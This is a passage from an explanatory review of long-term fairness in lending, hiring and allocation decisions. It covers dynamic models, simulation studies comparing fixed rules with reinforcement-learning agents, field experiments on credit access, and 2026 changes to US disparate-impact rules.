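In general, this gain equals the loss on a default times the difference between ρ after a repayment and ρ at the break-even point. Here it is 4 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.4. The gain is positive whenever a repayment makes the next repayment more likely, so a lender that counts only its loan profits easily meets the condition. If fairness means a low refusal rate for the worse-off group, then some higher weight dominates every sufficiently small weight.

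If fairness means equal rates, the bank may also refuse more applicants from the advantaged group and lose the later profits from them. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore require the bank's gain on the disadvantaged group to exceed its loss on the advantaged one. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the advantaged one, because the gap could then grow in the opposite direction.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on credit scores, for a bank that gained 1 from a repayment and lost 5 from a default. The limit of about 0.19 reported earlier, below which every weight was a mistake, assumed that a repayment adds 75 points. They also tried a smaller and a larger gain:

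| Points added by a repayment | Some higher weight dominates every weight below | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants did not change. The case for a high weight is stronger when a repayment helps the borrower more. The weights do not carry over to other data, because Valdrighi and colleagues rescaled loss and fairness by their ranges in this dataset.

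With the difference in acceptance rates as the measure instead, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 as the weight approached 0.4. White applicants were the large majority, so the business lost from them exceeded the gain on Black applicants.

These comparisons leave out the bank's first-round losses, which makes no difference for applicants at the break-even point. In the example, however, an applicant with ρ = 0.7 costs the bank 0.5 in the first round, and if a repayment would lift ρ to 0.9, the second loan earns back only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on average. A bank that added up both rounds would therefore usually prefer a smaller weight than the table suggests, while one that expected many further loans might prefer a larger one. Valdrighi and colleagues leave further rounds to future work.

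### Fewer errors because applicants became less qualified

The results are more troubling if the decision-maker measures its loss by accuracy, counting as errors both accepting people who default and refusing people who would have repaid. Suppose each error adds 1 to the loss, and only a default changes ρ. If the lender refuses an applicant with ρ = 0.5, the expected loss from refusing them again in the next round is 0.5. If the lender accepts them instead, half the time they repay and ρ stays at 0.5. The other half of the time they default and ρ falls to, say, 0.2, so refusing them in the next round would be a mistake only one time in five. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected loss from a refusal in the next round is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35.

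The lender's measured performance has improved because some applicants have become less likely to repay. Valdrighi and colleagues found the same effect in the credit data when they let scores fall after a default but never rise. As they increased the fairness weight, Black applicants' average chance of repayment fell and the lender's accuracy improved, but a loss based only on the profits from accepted applicants did not improve.

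Equal opportunity can fail in a similar way, because it counts a refusal as harmful only if the person would have repaid. If refusals lower people's chance of repayment more than defaults do, a lender can improve its measured fairness by refusing more people, who then no longer count as likely to repay. A lender also can't directly observe either measure for the people it refuses, because of selective labels.

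### Whether profit and fairness conflict, and who pays first

The theorems on investment and the results on fairness weights both rely on loans that a far-sighted lender would want to make anyway. They are good evidence that some of the apparent conflict between fairness and profit comes from looking at a single round or at old data. But a conflict remains if fairness requires lending to people who will never become profitable, or refusing profitable borrowers in the advantaged group.

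Fairness can reduce profit even over a long period. In simulations over 200 steps, Rateike and colleagues found that the short-term policy with no fairness aim accumulated the most profit under every version of the population's response they tried. Short-term policies with a fairness penalty lost money overall. The policy designed for a fair final state made a profit, but less than the policy with no fairness aim.

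The lender bears the first losses, such as 0.5 on each loan to an applicant with ρ = 0.7. It recovers them only if the borrower comes back, but a borrower whose record has improved can take the next loan from a competitor. A lender may therefore refuse to make these loans even when lenders as a whole would profit from them.

Borrowers who default are also worse off, because they lose points and, under the first investment policy, never get another loan. Mouzannar and colleagues connect their results to the debate over the mismatch hypothesis, the claim that affirmative action can harm people by admitting them to places they are not prepared for. In their model, either side can be right, depending on whether the groups eventually become equal.

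## Simulation experiments: fixed rules against trained agents

In a simulation, researchers can run several decision-makers on the same population for hundreds of rounds. Some follow a fixed, human-designed rule, such as maximising each round's profit under an equal-opportunity constraint. Others are trained agents, usually neural networks that learn a policy by trial and error inside the simulation. Trained agents have outperformed fixed rules in most of these comparisons, though part of their advantage comes from how researchers set up the tests.

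### Fixed rules over many rounds

In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues took three problems that others had studied for a single round and simulated them over many rounds. They used ML-fairness-gym, an open-source toolkit from Google. Most of the later experiments use the same toolkit's simulations.

Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes the lending problem, in which applicants come from two groups with different credit scores. A repayment raises the borrower's score and so the group's average, while a default lowers both. One bank maximises its short-term profit, and another does so under an equal opportunity constraint at every step.

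D'Amour and colleagues found that the equal opportunity bank sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group, and that the gap in average scores ended up wider than under the profit-maximising bank. This matches the harm to scores that Liu and colleagues had found in one round. But over the whole run, the disadvantaged group also received many more loans from the equal opportunity bank.

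In a second result, the bank approved the same share of good borrowers in both groups at every step, but the shares over the whole run differed. Srinivasan calls this Simpson's paradox. It arises because the number of good borrowers in each group changes from step to step, so strict and lenient periods carry different weight in each group's overall rate.

In the attention problem, an agency divides a few units of attention, such as inspectors, among several sites to discover incidents. Incidents become rarer at a site that gets attention and more common at one that doesn't. Fairness means discovering the same share of incidents at every site. A greedy rule sends each unit wherever it is most likely to find an incident. Yu and colleagues report that, of the rules D'Amour and colleagues tested, the greedy one discovered the most incidents and was also the fairest, even though it looks unfair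 in a single round.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two inspectors always travel together to the site with more incidents, and each discovers one incident a week. Site 1 starts with 5 incidents a week and site 2 with 3. A visit lowers a site's weekly incidents by 1, and a week without a visit raises them by 0.5. In the first week, the inspectors discover 40 per cent of the incidents at site 1 and none at site 2. By the third week site 2 has more incidents, so they go there, then alternate between the sites each week. After seven weeks they have discovered 35 per cent of all incidents at site 1 and 27 per cent at site 2.

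In the third problem, college admissions, applicants can pay to raise their scores, for instance by buying test preparation. Suppose everyone with a natural score of at least 60 is qualified, and applicants can buy up to 10 extra points. A college that admits everyone who scores at least 60 gets many unqualified students in the first year. If the college keeps adjusting the cut-off based on its results, the cut-off eventually rises to 70, which no unqualified applicant can reach. But if members of group A can afford only 5 extra points, the college refuses qualified members of A with natural scores from 60 to 64. It admits members of B with the same natural scores, but they have to pay for preparation they did not need before.

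### Changing the advantage instead of the reward

The banks in D'Amour and colleagues' lending simulation do not plan ahead. Yu and colleagues replaced them with agents trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. After each batch of simulated decisions, PPO makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A decision's advantage is the long-term reward expected after it, minus the average expected in the same state under the current policy.

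Yu and colleagues leave the reward alone and change the advantage. Let Δₜ be the group gap before the decision, Δₜ₊₁ the gap after it, and ω the tolerance. The adjusted advantage is

β₀ × advantage − β₁ × max(0, Δₜ − ω) − β₂ × max(0, Δₜ₊₁ − Δₜ),

where the last term applies only if Δₜ is above ω. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the gap is 20. Refusing the next applicant would raise the gap to 22, and approving them would lower it to 19. Both decisions lose 15β₁ for the existing gap, and the refusal loses a further 2β₂ for widening it.

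The first deduction is the same whichever decision the agent makes. In the standard theory of policy gradients, subtracting the same amount from every action in a state does not change the average update. PPO departs from that theory somewhat because it limits the size of each update. Even so, most of the incentive to be fair probably comes from the last term, which depends only on the next step. The method also still requires someone to choose the weights β₀, β₁ and β₂ and the tolerance.

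Yu and colleagues compared this agent with hand-designed rules and three other trained agents. One of the three had no fairness aim, one had a fairness penalty in its reward, and one used constrained policy optimisation, which maximises reward under a long-run constraint. They reported the results mostly as graphs.

In the lending simulation, which had seven score levels, the equal opportunity rule had the smallest gap. The agent with the adjusted advantage earned more than the rule and had a comparable gap, although only the rule was given the true repayment probabilities. The constrained agent was among the fairest but made no profit.

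In the attention problem, six units covered five sites in one version and ten in another. With five sites, the adjusted advantage and the fairness penalty did about equally well, and both earned more reward than the greedy rule. With ten sites, the adjusted advantage beat the penalty on both reward and fairness. The constrained agent was about as fair but took two to three times as long to train. The greedy rule failed as incidents rose out of control.

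The collapse follows from the numbers Yu and colleagues chose. Each unit of attention lowers the incident rate at its site by 0.1, and the rate at each neglected site rises by 0.1. The greedy rule tends to concentrate on one site at a time. If it sends all six units to one of five sites, the total rate changes by −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 per round. With ten sites, the change is −0.6 + 0.9 = +0.3, so incidents accumulate. A designer could have written a better fixed rule that gave one unit to each of six sites, which would have lowered the total by 0.2 per round even with ten sites.

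The reward function also affected the ranking. With five sites, the constrained agent scored badly because it pushed incident rates to zero early. The reward rises with each incident discovered and falls with each one missed, so an agent that prevents every incident receives zero. In a later version of the task, Xu and colleagues changed the reward to minus the number of missed incidents, which makes prevention worthwhile.

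The third task was to give one vaccine at a time to members of a small social network during an epidemic, while keeping the ratio of vaccinations to new infections similar in two communities. The agents trained with the adjusted advantage and with the fairness penalty again did about equally well. Both kept the gap between the communities' ratios near zero and earned more reward than a rule that vaccinated the people with the most contacts. The constrained agent was fair but earned the least reward.

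Yu and colleagues conclude that trained agents can be both fairer and more effective than known rules. Two details weaken the evidence that fairness does not reduce performance. In the attention and vaccination tasks, the reward they plot seems to include the fairness term, so a fair agent scores higher partly by definition. In lending, the agent trained without a fairness aim earned less than the agents with the adjusted advantage or the fairness penalty. It could have learned the same policies as those agents, so its training must have failed to find the most profitable policy.

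### Counting benefits over the whole period

Two groups can have equal acceptance rates in every round but very different rates over the whole period. Suppose group A sends a lender 90 applicants in the first round and 10 in the second, while group B sends 10 and then 90. If the lender refuses everyone in the first round and accepts everyone in the second, it accepts 10 per cent of A's applicants and 90 per cent of B's.

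Xu and colleagues call their measure for such cases equal long-term benefit rate (ELBERT). It divides a group's total benefits by its total demand. For demographic parity, this means approvals divided by applications. For equal opportunity, the benefits are loans to people who repay, and the demand is the number of applicants who would repay. The group gap is the difference between the highest and lowest benefit rates, which is 80 points in the example.

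Their objection to per-round measures is that they value people differently according to when they apply. Approving one more member of A raises the group's acceptance rate by 1.1 points in the first round, when there are 90 applicants, and by 10 points in the second, when there are 10. A lender that wants to raise A's per-round rates therefore gets nine times as much credit for an approval in the second round. Under ELBERT, each approval raises A's rate by 1 point in either round. (With a discount factor below 1, which the formal definition allows, timing matters again.)

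The agent maximises its total reward minus λ times the squared gap. The difficulty is that a benefit rate is one total divided by another, and the Bellman equation applies only to totals. Xu and colleagues solve this with the quotient rule from calculus. If S is a group's total benefit and D its total demand, a small change in the policy changes the rate by

(change in S − S/D × change in D)/D.

S and D are ordinary totals, so the agent can use standard methods to estimate a decision's advantage for each. It combines these with the advantage for profit and trains with PPO as usual. This approach counts how a decision affects the gap in all later rounds, which Yu and colleagues' method does not.

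With more than two groups, training on only the highest and lowest rates can be unstable, because the agent gets no signal about the groups in between. Xu and colleagues therefore use a smoothed gap that depends on every group. With five groups and their chosen setting, the smoothed gap can exceed the true gap by up to 16 points.

In lending, the agent trained with ELBERT ended with an equal opportunity gap of 2 points. The agent with no fairness aim had a gap of 16 points, while Yu and colleagues' agent and an agent penalized for past gaps each had a gap of more than 8. In vaccination, ELBERT reached a gap of 0.01 with no loss of reward compared with the agent that had no fairness aim. The penalty agent reached the same gap but earned much less reward. In the attention task, ELBERT had the smallest gap and the highest reward.

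Xu and colleagues built harder versions of the vaccination and attention tasks, and these results come from those versions. In the originals, all the fairness methods ended with almost the same small gap. The original attention task was the five-site one that Yu and colleagues had used. Even the agent with no fairness aim had a gap of only about 5 points on it, so it is a weak test of which fairness method is best.

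In lending, the gap closed partly because the disadvantaged group received more loans and partly because it ended up with fewer members who would repay. If a bank approves 40 of 80 good borrowers, the approval rate among them is 50 per cent. If 20 of the rejected borrowers stop being good borrowers and the bank still approves 40, the rate rises to 67 per cent, but nobody is better off. Xu and colleagues describe the actual decline in good borrowers as mild, and the benefit rates of both groups rose. In the attention task, however, the gap closed largely because incidents became more common at the best-served site and less common at the worst-served one. Xu and colleagues suggest adding a term to the reward that discourages unwanted changes in demand.

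### Agents that pursue both aims

Rateike and colleagues criticise trained agents for usually sacrificing short-term fairness for long-term goals. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, by Hu, Lear and Zhang, tries to achieve both by treating them separately. An override corrects individual decisions, and a term in the advantage reduces the gap between the groups' scores.

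In lending, the override uses data from the last 300 applicants. It reverses a decision if doing so would bring the groups closer to equal opportunity and the agent's confidence in the decision is within a set limit. The override does nothing at the start of training, but the limit rises as training continues. Under the published formula, it reaches 75 per cent after 63 iterations and 99.7 per cent at the end of training, at iteration 350, when the agent's confidence hardly restricts the override. The override resembles Cano and colleagues' shields but comes with no guarantee.

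Hu, Lear and Zhang measure long-term fairness by the Wasserstein distance between two groups' score distributions, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move along the score scale for the distributions to match. Their method lowers the agent's advantage when recent decisions are unfair and this distance grows, and raises it when recent decisions are fair and the distance shrinks. It leaves the advantage unchanged when fairness in recent decisions conflicts with long-term fairness.

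They prove that a small distance limits the acceptance gap for any policy whose approval probability changes gradually with the score. If the probability changes by at most 10 percentage points per score level and the distance is 1.5 levels, the acceptance rates differ by at most 15 points. The result does not cover the strict cut-offs in many lending rules, where the probability jumps from 0 to 1. If one group's scores all lie just above the cut-off and the other's just below, the distance could be tiny even though everyone in the first group is accepted and no one in the second is.

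In the lending simulation, Hu, Lear and Zhang's agent, Yu and colleagues' agent and the equal opportunity rule all kept the recent gap in decisions below 10 points and earned similar rewards. Hu, Lear and Zhang's agent also had the smallest gap in scores, and that gap kept falling. Under Yu and colleagues' agent, the score gap grew and was the widest of all the methods compared. An agent whose objective doesn't include the groups' scores can therefore plan ahead and make roughly equal decisions while the score gap grows.

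Lear and Zhang ask when the two aims are compatible. Part of the gap in qualification gains comes directly from the immediate effect of approvals. They relate this direct part to benefit fairness, a one-round definition from Plecko and Bareinboim. Benefit fairness requires that people who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, regardless of group.

Suppose a loan raises a high scorer's qualifications by 2 points and a low scorer's by 1, in both groups. The lender approves 90 per cent of high scorers and 30 per cent of low scorers, so benefit fairness holds. If 40 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B are high scorers, the average direct gain is

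A: 0.4 × 0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.90,

B: 0.7 × 0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 = 1.35.

The lender can remove this difference only by giving people with the same expected benefit different chances in the two groups. If the groups had equal shares of high scorers, benefit fairness would make the direct gains equal, and the two aims would not conflict. In this model, the conflict comes from the existing inequality and should fade as the groups become more alike. Benefit fairness has less influence on the delayed gains, which depend on where people move later.

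Lear and Zhang tested this in three versions of the lending simulation, two of which used repayment probabilities from real loan data. Penalising the gap in qualification gains produced a smaller gap than Yu and colleagues' method or the long-term fairness term from Hu, Lear and Zhang, and profit stayed fairly competitive. Adding a penalty for violations of benefit fairness tended to lower profit, but increasing the weight of that penalty also reduced the direct part of the gap, as their theory suggests.

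They measure a gain by the change in the cube of the score level, reasoning that progress is harder near the top. A step from level 6 to level 7 therefore counts almost seven times as much as a step from 2 to 3. If everyone in both groups rises by one level, the group that started higher has gained more, and the agent incurs a penalty.

In a Stanford course project on mortgage lending, Millos-Lopez, Sigg and a co-author compared a per-round parity rule with agents trained with different fairness terms in their rewards. None of the agents closed the gap in scores, and large penalties made training unstable.

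### How the comparisons depend on their design

Yu and colleagues' agent appears in several of these studies, and its performance varies widely:

| Task | Yu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Hu, Lear and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Earned more than the equal opportunity rule, with a comparable gap | Gap more than four times ELBERT's | Small gap in decisions, widest gap in scores |
| Attention | Best overall with ten sites | Larger gap and lower reward than ELBERT | Most even attention, but reward among the lowest |
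| Vaccination | High reward and a gap near zero | Relatively large gap | Most even vaccination, but lowest reward |

The three teams used different versions of the tasks and different measures of fairness, and each team's method was best or tied for best on the measure it was built for. These results are useful evidence that an agent can learn to reduce a particular gap, but they do not establish a general ranking of methods.

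Tuning adds to the uncertainty. The fairness weight in ELBERT ranges from 10 in the original vaccination task to 200,000 in lending. Xu and colleagues raised it from 50 to 20,000 for the harder version of the attention task, but appear to have kept the same fairness weights for Yu and colleagues' agent in both versions. Raising ELBERT's weight usually reduced the gap, but beyond some point the gap could grow again. A higher weight decreased the reward in vaccination and increased it in lending. A fairness term cannot raise the highest possible reward, so the lending agent's policy was probably poorly trained at the lower weights.

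Results also vary between training runs. Lear and Zhang found so much variation that they trained each agent several times from different random starting points and averaged the results. Yu and colleagues averaged over ten evaluation runs in their lending tests, as did Hu, Lear and Zhang. If all ten runs used the same trained agent, the average would not show how much luck in training affected the ranking.

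The comparisons are weaker evidence about constraints and penalties than they seem. In lending, the fixed rule with a per-round constraint takes only the present round into account, whereas the agents with fairness terms plan ahead. An agent could therefore do better because it plans, because of how it enforces fairness, or both. The constrained agent in Yu and colleagues' tests plans ahead, but its constraint applies to the whole run rather than to each round, and its training often went badly. Deng and colleagues' test on credit scores is closer to a like-for-like comparison, because both the constrained and the penalised policies plan ahead.

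The trained agents also have information that no lender has. In the lending simulations, the equal opportunity gap includes refused applicants who would have repaid, and the simulator identifies them. When Valdrighi and colleagues restricted Yu and colleagues' method to data from accepted applicants, it hardly reduced the gap. Training also takes many decisions. Xu and colleagues trained for 2 million steps in lending, with one applicant per step, and for up to 20 million in the other tasks. A real lender would have to train its agent in a simulator first, so its policy would depend on how well the simulator matched actual borrowers.

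The lending simulator makes some favourable assumptions about those borrowers. A refusal does not lower an applicant's score, and the next applicant is equally likely to come from either group, however often the bank has refused that group. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, instead let applicants give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how the lender treats others. Without fairness constraints, apparent gains in fairness came from disadvantaged applicants leaving, which cannot happen in the simulator the other studies share.

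In their model of college admissions, Segal, George and Dimitrakakis assume that a societal bias lowers disadvantaged students' chances of success and that admissions can change this bias over time. They find that the long-term fairness of a college that only maximises utility depends on how the bias responds to admissions.

### Testing the assumptions themselves

She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, vary the assumptions systematically. They simulate a system under every combination of a set of design choices and assumptions about the world, then use regression to estimate how much each one contributes to the differences in long-term fairness. They applied this to three systems:

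| System | Combinations | Most influential factor | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | Whether the bank maximises profit alone or under equal opportunity | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Which of two prediction models the system uses | 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | Share of crimes that police discover outside predicted hotspots | 69% |

The designer controls the most influential factor in the first two systems, but in policing it is an assumption about how many crimes the police discover outside the hotspots. The simulated police discover between 20 and 50 per cent of these crimes, and the model learns from the crimes they discover. The lower this figure is, the more the police return to the same districts. A researcher who fixed the figure at one value could draw a confident conclusion about fairness that depended mostly on that value.

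In the lending experiment, She and colleagues measured fairness by the largest increase in the acceptance gap since the first step, and the profit-maximising bank scored better than the equal opportunity bank. By that measure, a bank whose gap stays at 30 points scores better than one whose gap grows from 5 to 10. They also judged the equal opportunity bank by demographic parity, which it does not try to achieve. The result shows that the equal opportunity bank's acceptance gap tends to grow more, but not which bank has the larger gap.

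The number of points that a borrower loses after a default explained only about 1 per cent of the variation by itself. However, She and colleagues' sensitivity analysis covered losses of only 16 to 40 points, so it can't show the effect of larger losses, such as the 150 points that Liu and colleagues assumed. It also did not vary the harm from refusals.

They did not test the simulations against real outcomes, which they consider extremely difficult and ethically questionable. They note instead that their lending result agrees with Liu and colleagues' theory. This agreement is weak support because both studies use the same credit data and a similar model of how scores change.

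Checking many assumptions need not take long. She and colleagues got a similar ranking of the factors in lending from 33 well-chosen combinations instead of all 768, which cut computing time from 2.3 hours to 6 minutes. Trained agents would take longer, since each new set of assumptions may require retraining, but even a few dozen combinations would show whether a method still performs better outside the environment its designers chose.

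## Field studies of credit and hiring, and what regulators check

Simulations can show which assumptions matter, but testing those assumptions requires data on real people. Most of the models depend on what happens to marginal applicants, the people a decision-maker would only just refuse. In Zhang and colleagues' model, equal rates tend to narrow the gap between groups if acceptance makes these applicants more qualified later, and widen it if acceptance makes them less qualified. The best evidence comes from lending, where one company used a computer to select at random which marginal applicants to approve.

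### Random approvals in South Africa

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a South African lender that made four-month loans at an annual rate of 200 per cent. In late 2004, about 3,000 people applied for a first loan at eight of its branches. Loan officers approved 1,405 of them as usual and classed 705 of the rest as clear refusals and 787 as marginal. A computer selected 325 of the marginal applicants at random and displayed a message to approve them. The chance of selection was one in two for those with better credit scores and one in four for the others.

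Only 53 per cent of the selected applicants got a loan, because staff had financial reasons to avoid risk and often ignored the message. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone the computer selected with everyone it did not. Only 2 per cent of the second group got a loan, so the effect on an actual borrower is roughly twice the difference between the groups. The employment, poverty and hunger figures come from a survey of 626 households six to twelve months after the application, and the credit scores come from a credit bureau:

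| Outcome | Selected applicants compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Working at the time of the survey | 11 points more likely |
| Household income above the poverty line | 7.4 points more likely |
| Someone in the household went hungry in the past 30 days | 5.8 points less likely |
| Has a credit score after one year | 7.6 points more likely |
| Has a credit score after two years | 6.7 points more likely |
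| Credit score, among people who have one | No detectable change |

Selected applicants did worse on an index of depression and stress, although the evidence for this is weaker.

These results support the "leg-up" assumption, at least for jobs and income, and count against the assumption that a refusal leaves the applicant where they were. Everyone had a confirmed job when they applied, so the difference in employment means that more of the refused applicants were later out of work. Karlan and Zinman think the loans helped people through emergencies that would have kept them from getting to work. A separate question about leaving a job gave a difference of only 2.8 points, so the true effect may be well below 11 points.

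Karlan and Zinman can rule out an average fall in credit scores of more than about 11 points per selected applicant, or very roughly 22 per borrower. This result is harder to interpret because the loans also gave some people a score for the first time, so the two groups of people with scores are not strictly comparable.

Karlan and Zinman estimate that the lender made about $32 on each marginal loan, even though 28.5 per cent of these borrowers did not repay in full. The loans were profitable because the interest rate was high. A borrower who took 1,000 rand owed four payments of 367.50, or 1,470 in total. If defaulters paid nothing, the lender would break even when 1,000/1,470, or 68 per cent, of borrowers repaid. The bank in Liu and colleagues' example needed 80 per cent to repay. A higher interest rate lowers the lender's break-even point but does not help a borrower who defaults, so the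 assumption that every profitable loan also helps the borrower is least likely to hold for loans with high interest rates.

The experiment tests only loans near the margin. It gave no chance of selection to the 705 clear refusals, the kind of applicants demographic parity can push a lender to approve when one group is a small minority. It also covers a single loan from a single lender. Karlan and Zinman did not compare racial groups, and they could not follow repeat borrowing for long because the lender merged with a bank. Their data suggest that marginal borrowers who returned were more profitable the second time, as the models of investment assume, but this may be because most of those who returned had repaid their first loan.

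### High-cost loans in Britain

By contrast, Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2021), in *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness*, found that taking a loan from a British high-cost lender lowered applicants' credit scores and the amount they later borrowed from banks, but did not affect whether they repaid later debts. The loan did not have these effects on applicants whom lenders already considered high-risk.

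*High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (2016), a draft of the paper, describes two comparisons. The first uses the lender's random assignment of applications to loan officers. Applicants who drew a lenient officer were more likely to get a loan, so comparing them with those who drew a stricter one gives the effect on an average applicant. The second compares people just above and just below the lender's cut-off, which gives the effect on marginal applicants. In the 2017 draft by Liberman and colleagues, the average applicant's score fell immediately and permanently, while marginal applicants, who already had poor credit records, saw no change. Both drafts also reported more defaults among average applicants, but the published version does not, so the finding on repayment is less secure than the finding on scores.

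In Liu and colleagues' model, the score determines the chance of repayment, so a borrower whose score falls has become a worse risk. In the British data, scores fell although borrowers apparently became no riskier. Other lenders seem to have treated the loan itself as a bad sign. If so, and if one group relies more on high-cost credit than another, that group's scores will understate how well it repays. Liu and colleagues find fairness rules most useful in this case. The models also have only one lender, so they leave out how one lender's approval affects the next lender's decisions.

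Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, had far more data, covering 99 per cent of the payday loans approved in the United Kingdom over two years, matched to credit files. They also compared applicants on either side of lenders' cut-offs. Getting a loan harmed these marginal applicants. It briefly relieved their shortage of cash and led them to take on more credit, but their defaults then rose and stayed higher.

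The South African and British loans were both expensive, so price alone does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that people who were refused loans in South Africa did not simply borrow elsewhere, and some were later out of work. The transition probabilities in the models seem specific to a particular loan and market, so a lender could not safely copy them from one study.

A single number may also be too simple a measure of qualification. In *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access Using Randomized Supply Decisions to Estimate the Impacts*, Karlan and Zinman report a similar experiment with small businesses in Manila. They found some evidence that profits rose, apparently because owners let unproductive workers go. Borrowing households also appeared to move from work into education, and it is hard to say whether that made them more qualified.

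### Employers whose duties ended

Until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, Executive Order 11246 required firms that sold to the US federal government to take affirmative action on race and sex. A firm's duties ended when it stopped being a contractor. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) used the dates on which firms gained and lost contractor status to study the effect of these duties. In the five years after a workplace first became subject to them, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. After the duties ended, the share kept rising at a similar pace.

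This persistence fits Coate and Loury's other case and Hu and Chen's model, in which a temporary rule has a lasting effect, better than it fits Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium, in which employers return to the stricter standard once the rule is lifted. But Miller attributes the persistence partly to employers improving how they screened applicants while under the rule. Most of the models leave this out because they assume the decision-maker's ability to recognise a qualified person never changes. The finding therefore supports temporary rules without showing that acceptance made workers more qualified.

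The duties also differed from the constraints in the models, because contractors had to set goals and try to reach them but did not have to hire at equal rates. The study does not show how Black workers as a whole fared, since a workplace can raise its share of Black workers by hiring people who would otherwise have worked for a competitor.

Miller's data came from EEO-1 reports, in which employers report the race and sex of their staff to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the requirement to file them. Without these reports, it would be much harder to repeat the study for later years.

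### Planning systems in use

A few organisations have used an MDP to make real decisions. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom stop listening. Its staff have time to call only some of them. Mate and colleagues (2022), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, modelled each woman as a small MDP with two states, listening and not listening, and recommended calling the women whom a call would help most over time. In a seven-week study of 23,003 women, this reduced the loss of listeners by about 30 per cent.

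The reward in that study counted women who were listening and had no fairness penalty. The only constraint was the number of calls. In *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, Verma and colleagues (2024) developed a method that also divides a limited budget fairly between groups, but they tested it on existing data rather than in live use.

Trench and colleagues (*Managing Credit Lines and Prices for Bank One Credit Cards*, 2003) used an MDP to set card holders' credit limits and interest rates to maximise the present value of profit. The MDP outperformed the bank's existing method in tests lasting more than a year. No lender or employer is publicly known to include a fairness penalty in its reward, so there is no field evidence on how one would work.

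### The four-fifths guideline

The best-known numerical test of equal treatment in US hiring comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest rate among the groups, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The employer must then show that the selection method is related to the job.

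This is a form of demographic parity that limits the ratio of the rates rather than their difference. Rates of 10 and 7 per cent fail, even though their gap of 3 points is smaller than the 12-point gap between rates of 60 and 48 per cent, which pass. A policy that meets a per-round constraint of 5 points can therefore fail the guideline when few applicants succeed.

Chance can also push one group's acceptance rate below four fifths of the other's. If an employer considers 25 people from each of two groups and accepts each person with probability one half, this happens about 42 per cent of the time. The Guidelines therefore let agencies consider statistical significance and, when the numbers are small, look at a longer period. But combining years can change the result, as in the earlier example of a lender whose acceptance rates for two groups were equal in each round but 10 and 90 per cent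 overall.

The Guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the federal government's own personnel rules dropped all references to them from 31 July. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but National Law Review noted that it had not yet issued a final rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

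Employers can still lose a case over unequal selection rates. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion does not have the force of law, and a lawyer interviewed by SHRM, a human resources association, points out that workers can still sue under Title VII.

### Disparate impact in lending

A rule has a disparate impact if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without mentioning the group and without a good business reason. Until 2026, lenders could be liable for this under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule that removed the disparate-impact test from the regulation. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

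The rule took effect on 21 July. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In October, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts asked a federal court to overturn the changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have suspended the rule, but courts could still reject the CFPB's interpretation.

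States can apply their own laws. In September, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment and other areas, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. A lender operating nationwide may therefore have to meet a state test that the federal regulator no longer applies.

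### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Many of the models achieve equal rates by giving each group its own score threshold. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited US employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits treating applicants differently on similar grounds. The main exception was for special purpose credit programmes, which serve disadvantaged groups, but the CFPB's new rule prohibits lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies.

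Voluntary affirmative action has also become riskier. In June 2026, the EEOC withdrew 1979 guidelines that had given employers a defence if they followed them in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Another law firm, Arnall Golden Gregory, notes in *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action* that the withdrawal does not make voluntary plans illegal.

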